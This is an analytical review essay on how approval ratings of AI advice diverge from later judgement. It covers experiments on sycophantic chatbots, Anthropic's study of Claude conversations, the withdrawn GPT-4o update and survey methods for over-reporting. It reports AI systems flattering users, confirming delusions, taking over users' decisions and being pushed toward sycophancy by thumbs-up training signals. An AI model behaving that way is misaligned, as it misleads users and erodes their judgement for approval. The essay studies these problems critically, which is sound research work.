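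In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the AI to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Afterwards, people rated the advice and said how right they thought they had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

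On seven-point scales, people who got the flattering version rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher than people who got the critical one, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

The effects on people's judgement were larger in two further experiments. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added the second when they published the work in *Science*. About 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Flattery lowered willingness to make amends by 1.34 points in one experiment and 1.04 in the other. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read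 a flattering one. Whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

Cheng and colleagues measured approval and a possible harm, not whether people would endorse the advice on reflection. Calling it a harm assumes that the person ought to make amends. The Reddit verdicts give that assumption some support in the imagined disputes. In the real ones, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In those cases, an assistant that talked them out of apologising would have helped them.

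At the end of the study, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the AI's stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement of their behaviour. That would have been a good time to ask for a second rating, but they don't describe one. If participants still thought the advice was good after learning that the AI would have sided with them whatever they said, they would be endorsing it in a much stronger sense. Asking them to rate it again after reading the other person's account of the quarrel would be an even harder test.

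Comparing a flattering AI with a critical one also makes the results hard to interpret. People may have rated the flattering version higher because they liked flattery or because they disliked being told off, and the critical version may have produced some of the difference in willingness to apologise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) therefore included a neutral AI that took no side. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them less able to see the other side, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this result suggests that some of the effect they found came from the criticism.

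Ibrahim and colleagues also followed people for longer, over three weeks. Participants in the main study had up to 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used no AI. The problems could tempt people into bad decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People consistently found the flattering AI more helpful than the others, and felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. Those who used it were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people.

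These participants answered the same questions many times, but each helpfulness rating concerned the conversation they had just finished. They never rated how the first week's advice had turned out. The researchers also didn't tell them about the effect on their social lives, so we don't know whether knowing about it would have changed anyone's opinion of the AI. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles briefly, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They more often said that it understood them best, which may be a good reason to choose a companion but not an adviser.

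Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked for the same conflict between approval and accuracy. They told one version of a model to put accuracy first and two others to flatter the user to different degrees, and they gave a fourth, ordinary version no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6% and the most flattering with 8.7%. But in discussions with 200 people, the accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the ordinary version.

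The discussions were about policies such as a four-day working week, which have no correct answer, and the accuracy figures came from separate tests without participants, so the results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and add that people may have disliked the way the accurate version expressed disagreement. In a second study, another 198 people revised emails with the AI's help, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. People also rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already quite flattering.

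### Ratings and what people had been led to expect

Even after people see the results, their ratings may reflect more than those results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first read a page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, named a better model than the one they would use for another third, and named a worse one for the rest. They then produced an image, a message to a potential employer and some humorous acronyms.

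Before using the model, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected the worse one rated it 4.79. After they used it, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The quality of the finished work improved with the model's real ability, but how the model was introduced made no measurable difference to it.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings, measuring everything in standard deviations. Ratings rose by about 0.5 for each additional standard deviation in how well the model had met or exceeded a person's expectations. They rose by 0.36 to 0.47, depending on the scale, for each additional standard deviation in how much more confident the person had become about working with the model. The corresponding figures for the quality of the work were −0.01 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

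The finding about quality is less certain than it looks. An AI judge scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Noise in the scores would hide part of any real link between quality and ratings. Participants also did not see the scores before rating the model again, so they may not have known how good their acronyms were. The other two predictors have an advantage over quality because a person who enjoyed the session is likely to answer all the questions about it more favorably.

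Still, the result matters for hindsight feedback, because the second ratings in Liang and colleagues' study may partly reflect disappointment. The buyers had often heard a false promise, and they might have given a higher second rating to an assistant that sold them the same unsuitable television without promising anything. Training on second ratings could then teach an assistant to lower people's expectations as well as to give better advice. That would be a smaller problem than lying about the product, but it is a reason to collect an objective score alongside the rating.

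Annotators who compare two unlabelled answers are less exposed to this effect, because they don't know which model wrote each answer unless they recognise its style. The effect is more likely to distort ratings that users give inside a product they have seen advertised.

### Correctness, goals and regret

These experiments all compare approval with something else, but the comparisons don't measure the same thing:

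| Study | What people approved | What the researchers compared it with | Did the same people rate again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Shopping advice | Whether the purchase met a set goal, and whether buyers returned it | Yes, after learning the outcome |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers and programs | Correctness | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Advice about a conflict | Willingness to make amends | No |
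| Ibrahim and colleagues | Conversations about personal problems | Satisfaction with social life | Yes, but about new conversations |
| Naveed and Fain | Discussions of policy | Accuracy in separate tests | No |
| Morabito and colleagues | A model's usefulness and intelligence | Quality of the finished work | Yes, after using the model |

The same advice can pass one of these standards and fail another. The assistant that sold the $950 dishwasher made a false statement, but it mostly met the customer's goal and caused no regret. An assistant that correctly says no television in the shop has 8K resolution gets full marks for accuracy but a goal score of zero, and may leave the customer annoyed. A customer can also regret following advice that was correct and met their stated goal, for example if they buy an 8K television and then realise that they never watch anything in 8K.

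In that last case, the customer's goal was mistaken, and only the customer can discover that. Researchers would count the sale as a success if they scored it against the original requirement or an answer key. They could detect the mistake with a second rating if they waited until the customer had used the television for a while and let them say that they had asked for the wrong thing. The buyers in the shopping experiment couldn't discover such a mistake, because the requirement wasn't their own and the television didn't exist.

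## Ratings in everyday use and what users say later

People who use an assistant in daily life choose their own goals and live with the results, so they can discover that they asked for the wrong thing. Users of Claude and ChatGPT also rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which gives developers far more judgements than any experiment could. But developers can rarely tell from the logs what users thought later, because most people who regret taking advice have no reason to come back and say so.

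### Conversations that could mislead people

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might have undermined people's judgement, and checked whether users approved of them. An assistant can leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. Any of these may lead people to do things that don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what those values were, so they mostly graded the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

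A small Claude model removed conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a larger Claude model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs is mild when the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic, and severe when it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. A user who asks "should I send this now?" is handing over a decision in a mild way, while relying on the assistant for many decisions in several areas of life is severe.

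Most of the 1.5 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025, showed nothing of the kind. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

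The rates were much higher when people discussed personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. For all three kinds, conversations that the model flagged as moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than that. The paper's text gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

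### Ratings from people who had already acted

The researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user wishing they hadn't sent a message Claude drafted. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to regret an action or judgment, but above average when users had adopted a false belief.

The high and low ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show the same people approving of advice, following it and then changing their minds. Anthropic's summary says that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. But the model often put a conversation in this group because the user showed regret, and Sharma and colleagues give this as the reason for the low ratings. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the reply would not have been in the group, so the ratings can't show how often acting on advice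 leads to regret.

These ratings do show that an ordinary thumbs button can record a later judgement if the user returns to the conversation. The model read only the part of each conversation that came before the rated message, so these users had voiced their regret before they clicked. Their thumbs-downs were made in hindsight, like the second ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. Few users seem to return, since the model found signs of regretted or disowned actions in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270. Sharma and colleagues consider this a likely minimum. The model found no disowned moral judgements in that sample, so the low ratings for that group may be based on very few cases.

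Waiting to ask users for their ratings does not help when they never discover that their beliefs are false. People who thanked Claude for revealing a supposed conspiracy had time to reconsider, and they still approved.

### Other reasons for the extra approval

Flagged conversations may have got better ratings partly because of when they took place. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. So they would beat the overall average even if users rated them no better than other conversations in the same month. This could account for a gap of up to about four points, the difference between the best month and the average. Sharma and colleagues found that flagged conversations got better ratings across topics, but they don't describe comparing conversations within the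 same month.

Another is the choice to rate at all. Suppose 60% of users are happy with conversations in which Claude agreed with them, and 60% are happy with conversations in which it challenged them. Unhappy users whom Claude challenged may be annoyed enough to click thumbs-down. If 5% of them leave a rating, and 5% of happy users do too, 60% of the ratings are thumbs-up. Unhappy users may be less motivated to rate when Claude merely agreed with them. If only 2% of them do, while happy users still rate at 5%, 79% of the ratings are thumbs-up. Agreement then gets much better ratings, even though users are equally happy with both kinds of conversation.

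The model's grades add some uncertainty too. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that graded every conversation as mild would pass it on all but those a human graded as severe.

Some people may also be right to approve of handing over a decision. Sharma and colleagues give an example from a related test, in which someone with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives similar advice but leaves the decision to them. The researchers' grading model classed the first answer as disempowering. Anthropic's preference model, a reward model, scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73% of annotators would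 choose the first answer, and many of them would probably still be glad of it a month later.

That test used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. For each conversation, the researchers used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not show the strong bias that the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't correct for the problem either.

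Sharma and colleagues also checked whether people used Claude more for a topic in months when conversations about it were riskier. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development, but these figures cover only about 14 months. Any two quantities that both rise steadily over such a period will be closely correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

### Asking again two days later

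Asking users is a more direct way to learn what they think later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this, and eight people used it for two weeks. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension shows a pop-up for rating the conversation from 1 to 5 on several qualities. It then checks for a sign that the person has acted on the conversation.

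That sign is an email on the same topic as the conversation that also shares enough words with it. When the person opens such an email in Gmail, a second pop-up shows them the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. For example, someone who asked for cheap holiday destinations might see the pop-up when they open a booking confirmation.

The test for "enough words" makes a match like that harder to get than it sounds. The extension counts the words that appear in both texts, divides by the number of different words in the two texts combined, and requires a result above 0.5. If a booking confirmation has 100 different words and the conversation has 300, the result can't exceed 100/300, or 0.33, even if the conversation contains every word in the email. The rule therefore favours emails about as long as the conversation, which may not be the ones that report an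 outcome. Gebreegziabher and colleagues use an email as a prompt for reflection and don't claim that it proves anyone acted.

The extension recorded 182 conversations, most of them about homework. For 71 of them, the participants gave both ratings, on average 44 hours apart:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
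| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. Only trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running five tests. If none of the five qualities had changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

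The clarity result shows how little data is behind the table. If the 29 falls were independent, they would almost never all go the same way by chance, and the p-value would be far below the reported 0.068. The test's standard approximation gives 0.068 when four people all move in the same direction, so the researchers probably compared averages for each person, and only about four of the eight seem to have changed their clarity ratings. Comparing people is sensible because one person's ratings tend to move together, but it means the evidence comes from a handful of people, not 71 independent judgements.

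The rating scale may also explain some of the pattern. Someone who first gives 5 out of 5 for clarity can only lower that rating later, just as someone who first gives the lowest score for harm can only raise it. If most first ratings were close to those limits, ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings would look like disappointment. Asking some people to rate again at random times, without waiting for an email, would show how much of the change is related to outcomes.

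In interviews, participants described better reasons for changing their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy no longer applied. Another read several papers for a school project and then raised the assistant's scores for relevance and accuracy. A third said that the repeated questions had made them notice how often the assistant agreed with them. The study itself probably changed this person's judgement, much as election surveys lead some people to vote.

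Even with lower trust, participants kept reporting in daily check-ins that they agreed with the assistant and acted on its advice. It is unclear whether the new ratings would change what a reward model learns from comparisons, because that depends only on the gap between two answers. Participants in BITE rated one answer at a time, so the study can't show whether anyone would have switched to another. They also rated usefulness, which is probably the closest of these qualities to a thumbs-up, but the published comparison leaves it out.

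### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI relied on early reactions when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot, for all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update four days later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

OpenAI later explained why it hadn't caught the problem. The tests it ran before release generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare users given a new version with the rest, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no specific test for it at release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the A/B results persuaded the company to launch.

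In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update also added users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to training as an extra reward signal. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs data score them at 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.59. If it counts for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. The thumbs data could be right about most answers and still change the result in cases like this one.

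The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the mistake. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the tests measured how long people used the chatbot and how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI was therefore checking the model with the same kind of signal that had helped to train it. If flattery earns thumbs-ups in training, it will also earn them in the tests. The expert testers were a more independent check, but their doubts were vague, while the A/B tests produced specific numbers in the model's favor.

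OpenAI's account doesn't show that users came to regret what they first approved of, although the case is sometimes taken as proof of that. The people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the update in the tests. Some may have disliked it from the start, and others may have objected to what it told somebody else. The account is also a company's explanation of its own failure, and it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data rather than from other changes in the update. It is good evidence for the narrower point that OpenAI released a model real users had rated favourably and withdrew it within days.

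In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help at least with advice that soon goes wrong.

### Five days of advice without extra regret

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found no detectable increase in people's regret when an assistant had more information about them. They had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly gave each person an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, or one with neither.

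At the end, the groups reported similar levels of regret. On a seven-point scale, average regret was 0.08 points higher with memory and 0.14 points higher with the questionnaire than in the control group, and neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates are consistent with an increase of up to about 0.3 points, so a large effect is unlikely.

This doesn't contradict the regret that Sharma and colleagues found, because Akbulut and colleagues asked whether people regretted sharing information about themselves, not whether they regretted following the advice. Someone can be comfortable with having told an AI about a quarrel with their sister and still wish they hadn't sent the letter it suggested.

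Participants may also not have known how much they had shared. The researchers counted the personal details in each conversation, which rose from day to day in every group but faster with the assistant that had a memory. Yet people in that group did not report more intimate conversations or more disclosure than the others. They also answered the questions about regret before learning which assistant they had used, so they had no new facts on which to base their later judgement. Showing them a list of everything they had revealed would have been a stronger test. Participants could ask the researchers to delete their data, and the paper mentions only one such deletion, which suggests that few were seriously worried.

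With each session, people in all three groups rated the assistant slightly more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Ratings in BITE moved in the opposite direction, but BITE's participants went back to an old conversation, whereas these people rated a new one each time, as did the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

People can also follow advice without benefiting from it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

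### Rare cases and missing comparisons

Everyday data are most valuable for harms too rare or too serious to study in an experiment. Signs of regretted or disowned actions appeared in about one in 5,600 of the Claude conversations. At that rate, we would expect about one such case in the 4,960 conversations of Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can't ethically encourage people to end a relationship to see whether they regret it, but some of Claude's users ended relationships on their own.

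These records can't show what would have happened with a different answer. In conversations that could distort beliefs, users most often asked for confirmation and then built on what Claude told them. Some would probably have held the same beliefs without Claude, or found encouragement elsewhere. The experiments on flattery can isolate the effect of a reply because they assign replies at random, but they mostly measure that effect within minutes.

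Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The share of rated conversations that the model flagged rose during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues list several possible causes, including new models and users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. Better software help could also raise the share without any change in the risky conversations. Suppose 3 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 40 are complaints about broken code. If a new model prevents 30 of those complaints, only 70 ratings remain, and the risky share rises from 3% to 4.3%. The share of thumbs-ups would also rise, so the model would appear both riskier and more popular.

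An A/B test can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who asked for it. OpenAI's tests compared versions of GPT-4o in real use but measured only early reactions. Following up with the same users weeks later would be more informative, especially if it included those who never clicked a rating button. Outside researchers can rarely do this. Anthropic says these researchers have to rely on analyses the labs choose to publish, or on public datasets that overrepresent casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

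## Changing the question, the stakes or the time to think

A developer who can't follow users for weeks may still get a better first answer by asking differently. The right change depends on what is wrong with the answer. Someone who is embarrassed to admit they didn't vote needs an easier way to say so, but that won't help an annotator who has misunderstood what the label is for.

### Excuses for not voting

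The earliest attempts to reduce false claims of voting by rewording the survey question failed. Hanmer, Banks and White, in *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*, credit the first success to Robert Belli and colleagues in 1999, whose question addressed both bad memory and embarrassment. A long introduction helped people recall the election, and the answer options included less embarrassing ways to admit not voting, such as "I usually vote but didn't this time". Only people who chose "I am sure I voted" counted as voters.

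Belli and two co-authors later tested the parts separately in a telephone survey of 1,464 people after the 1998 congressional elections. Reported turnout was significantly lower with the full version than with either the standard question or the excuses without the long introduction. *How to Survey About Electoral Turnout* (Morin-Chassé, Bol and colleagues, 2017) puts the effect of the excuses at 4.6 percentage points, which wasn't quite statistically significant. *Good excuses* (Duff, Hanmer and colleagues, 2007) reports a larger effect in the 2002 American National Election Study, which gave half the respondents the standard question and half the excuses. The excuses lowered reported turnout by about 8 points.

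Morin-Chassé and colleagues repeated the comparison in 19 online surveys in Canada and four European countries. Across all 15,185 respondents, the excuses lowered reported turnout by 7.6 points, but the effect ranged from almost nothing after a provincial election in Ontario to 18 points in the Paris region after the 2014 European election. Both versions of the question began by saying that many people hadn't been able to vote, so that reassurance can't explain the difference. In *How to Survey About Electoral Turnout*, Morin-Chassé (2018) found that such reassurance did little by itself. After Canada's 2015 federal election, reported turnout was 87.9% without it and 87.0% with it, while official turnout was 68.3%.

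Reported turnout can be far too high even when the question offers excuses for not voting. Kuhn and Vivyan's *Reducing Turnout Misreporting in Online Surveys* reports turnout estimates for the 2015 British election of 91.2% from a direct question and 86.6% with excuses added. The second estimate was still 20 points above official turnout.

Most of these comparisons concern totals, and a lower total doesn't prove that individual answers are more accurate. Reported turnout would also fall if the words "I am sure" made some real voters hesitate. Morin-Chassé and colleagues describe an experiment in two Israeli cities that checked individual records. A few weeks after a local election, a question that offered excuses for not voting and had a long introduction lowered reported turnout by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. A year after the election, the same question seemed to raise it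 by 7 points. The Israeli researchers suspected that the long introduction had added to the social pressure.

### Telling people that someone will check

Hanmer and colleagues tested a blunter method in an online survey of 2,517 American citizens in the two weeks after the 2010 midterm elections. Everyone could choose from Belli's excuses for not voting, but a third of the sample also read that the researchers would compare their answers with public voting records. Another third read only a hint that people who say they voted sometimes did not. Catalist later matched the respondents to its voter database, so the researchers could check each person's answer.

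| Wording | Recorded non-voters who said they voted | False claims as a share of everyone | Answers that matched the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses only | 24.8% | 11.8% | 85.5% |
| Excuses and hint | about 20% | 9.4% | 87.1% |
| Excuses and warning of a check | 17.2% | 8.0% | 89.6% |

The warning made individual answers more accurate, not just the total. Based on these figures, the share of people with a recorded vote among those who said they had voted rose from about 81% to 86%. The improvement from the hint was small enough to be due to chance. Missed matches don't seem to explain the warning's effect, because false claims also fell by 7.6 points among people Catalist had found on the register, although that estimate is less certain (p = 0.076).

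Hanmer and colleagues think the warning works because a non-voter who might have lied to seem like a good citizen now risks looking like a liar, to the researchers or to themselves. The warning may also make people search their memories more carefully.

The excuses may also lead a few people who voted not to report it. In the first group, 14.5% of answers conflicted with the record, but only 11.8% were false claims of voting. The other 2.7% presumably came from recorded voters who didn't say they were sure they had voted. They would make up about one in twenty recorded voters, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the 2008 survey that Ansolabehere and Hersh checked.

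Preferences have no public record, so an AI developer can't give annotators the same warning. It could truthfully tell them that they will judge some of the same answers again after learning more. This might encourage them to read carefully, but it could also encourage them to remember and defend their first choice. In that case, the developer would get more consistent labels without learning whether anyone endorsed them.

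Researchers can also hide each person's answer, so that nobody has to admit anything. Kuhn and Vivyan gave some people a list of four activities, such as discussing the election with family, and gave others the same list with voting added. Each person reported only how many they had done. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.5, the difference would imply that 70% had voted. In their survey, this technique came closer to official turnout than the excuses did, and Tsai (2016), in *Solutions to Turnout Over-Reporting*, judged it better overall than the warning. However, PoliSciData's *List Experiments Can Be Less Accurate Than Direct Questions on Turnout* describes a later study with validated turnout that found the technique can introduce its own errors. A developer could use the technique to estimate how many annotators choose without reading both answers. It wouldn't identify those annotators,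 so it can't help correct their labels.

### Answers that cost nothing

People can also misstate a preference because nothing depends on their answer. Economists face this problem when they ask how much people would pay for something with no market price, such as cleaner water in a lake. Someone may say in a survey that they would pay $20 but refuse when asked for the money. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias.

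One common remedy is to remind respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. This resembles the hint in the voting experiment, which asked people to be careful without giving them a new reason to be. That hint had only a weak effect, so a reminder alone probably won't do much either, although paying for a lake and admitting to not voting are different enough that the result may not carry over.

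Researchers can instead ask how certain people are and count only the confident yes answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people would really pay the $20. In the survey, 290 of those 300 say yes, but so do 210 of the other 700, for a total of 500. If 240 of the 290 and 60 of the 210 are very certain, counting only those answers gives the correct total of 300. This is a useful improvement, since 80% of the counted answers are now true, up from 58%. But the correct total makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the count includes 60 people who wouldn't pay and misses 60 who would.

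The most direct remedy is to give people's decisions real consequences. Researchers can ask people to make ten decisions, then carry out one of them, chosen at random, with real money. This gives people a reason to take every decision seriously, though the researchers pay for only one. It doesn't prevent every mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people chose lotteries for real money and still often broke rules they had accepted.

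An annotator who rates a travel plan for an imaginary customer is much like someone asked about an imaginary bill. A developer could instead have annotators bring their own requests and then use the answers they pick. The kind of consequence matters, though. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites experiments in which annotators changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. These annotators took the consequences seriously, but their labels no longer showed what they would choose for themselves.

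### Asking for the judgement that the algorithm expects

A reward model can learn the wrong lesson from careful, honest labels if it is built on a mistaken assumption about what people are judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They taught people these values and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. The learning algorithm received only the choices, so the researchers could check whether it learned what the game rewarded.

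Suppose two paths start seven moves from the goal and each lasts three moves. Path A collects two coins and scores −1, but ends eight moves from the goal. Path B collects nothing and scores −3, but ends four moves away. A is 2 points ahead so far. If the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, A finishes with 41 points and B with 43, so B was the better decision.

The first standard, called partial return, counts only the points within the stretch shown. The second, called regret, measures how far each path falls short of the best possible driving. Under the usual formula, a gap of 2 means that 88% of people should choose A if they judge by partial return, or B if they judge by regret. If people use one standard and the algorithm assumes the other, it will infer the wrong preferences even from sincere answers.

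The researchers tried to get people to judge paths by whichever standard the algorithm assumed. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they displayed each path's partial return or regret. In others, with 9 or 10 people in each group, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures, or changed the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

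| Change | Partial return: labels fit better? | Partial return: better learning? | Regret: labels fit better? | Regret: better learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Yes | No, worse | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Yes | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Yes | Yes | Slightly, possibly by chance | Yes |

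"Better learning" means a vehicle trained on the labels more often came close to the best possible score. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test. Their tests of fit compare individual labels, but each person supplied up to 50, and one person's labels tend to be similar. Because of this and the small number of people, the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

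The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where each path ended up, including good or bad luck in the tunnels. The only significant shift was towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck.

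### What annotators believe about the system

Annotators may agree on what they want and still choose differently because they disagree about what the AI system can do. For example, an excellent driver should take a short road beside a cliff, but a poor driver should take the long way round. If surviving the short road is as good as falling off it is bad, and taking the long road is neutral, an annotator should prefer the short road only if the system will survive it more than half the time.

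In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect labels. They told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. Before labelling, one group saw a video of the car driving well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both clips showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other left more room for error.

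People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analysed only 46 people in each group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers people said they were extremely confident in, so the effect on ordinary labels could be different.

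A simulation tested whether an annotator's mistaken beliefs about an agent damage its training. The agent crossed a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200. Accurate beliefs usually helped. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated annotator who knew this led to an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 if the annotator assumed the agent had perfect control. But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, the annotator who wrongly assumed perfect control got the better result, 3.11 against 1.47.

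Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, or periodically showing them its current behaviour during training. The same could matter for a coding assistant. An annotator who thinks the assistant is careless may prefer a small fix to a thorough rewrite, even though they would want the rewrite from a programmer they trusted. If the developer reads that choice as a general taste for small fixes, the assistant will keep making them even after it has become good enough to do thorough rewrites.

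### "No preference", more facts and more time

If 46 of 100 annotators prefer A and the other 54 have to guess, with their guesses splitting evenly, the reward model learns the same 1-point gap as it would if 73 preferred A and 27 preferred B. If annotators can answer "no preference", the result depends on what the developer does with those 54 answers. Dropping them leaves 46 votes for A and none for B, and training will keep pushing the scores apart because no finite gap fits a unanimous vote. Counting each as half a vote for A and half for B restores the 73 to 27 split and the 1-point gap, without the noise from guessing.

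So the option doesn't automatically give the reward model a better score. Its main benefit is that the developer can tell indifference from real disagreement. Separating "I like them equally" from "I can't tell" helps, because someone who can't tell might have a clear preference after checking the facts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded the "can't tell" answers from their data, so their results describe only the comparisons on which people felt able to choose. Annotators may also use these options to avoid reading a long answer.

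A fact-checking aid might help the people who can't tell. The figures that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people were always correct, as an ideal aid would be. The researchers didn't tell people to use the figures, but the labels moved towards whichever one they showed. An aid that marks false statements but not missing information could likewise make annotators care more about falsehoods and less about omissions. If people trust a faulty aid as readily as they used these figures, it will also add the same error to everyone's labels, which is harder to detect than scattered mistakes.

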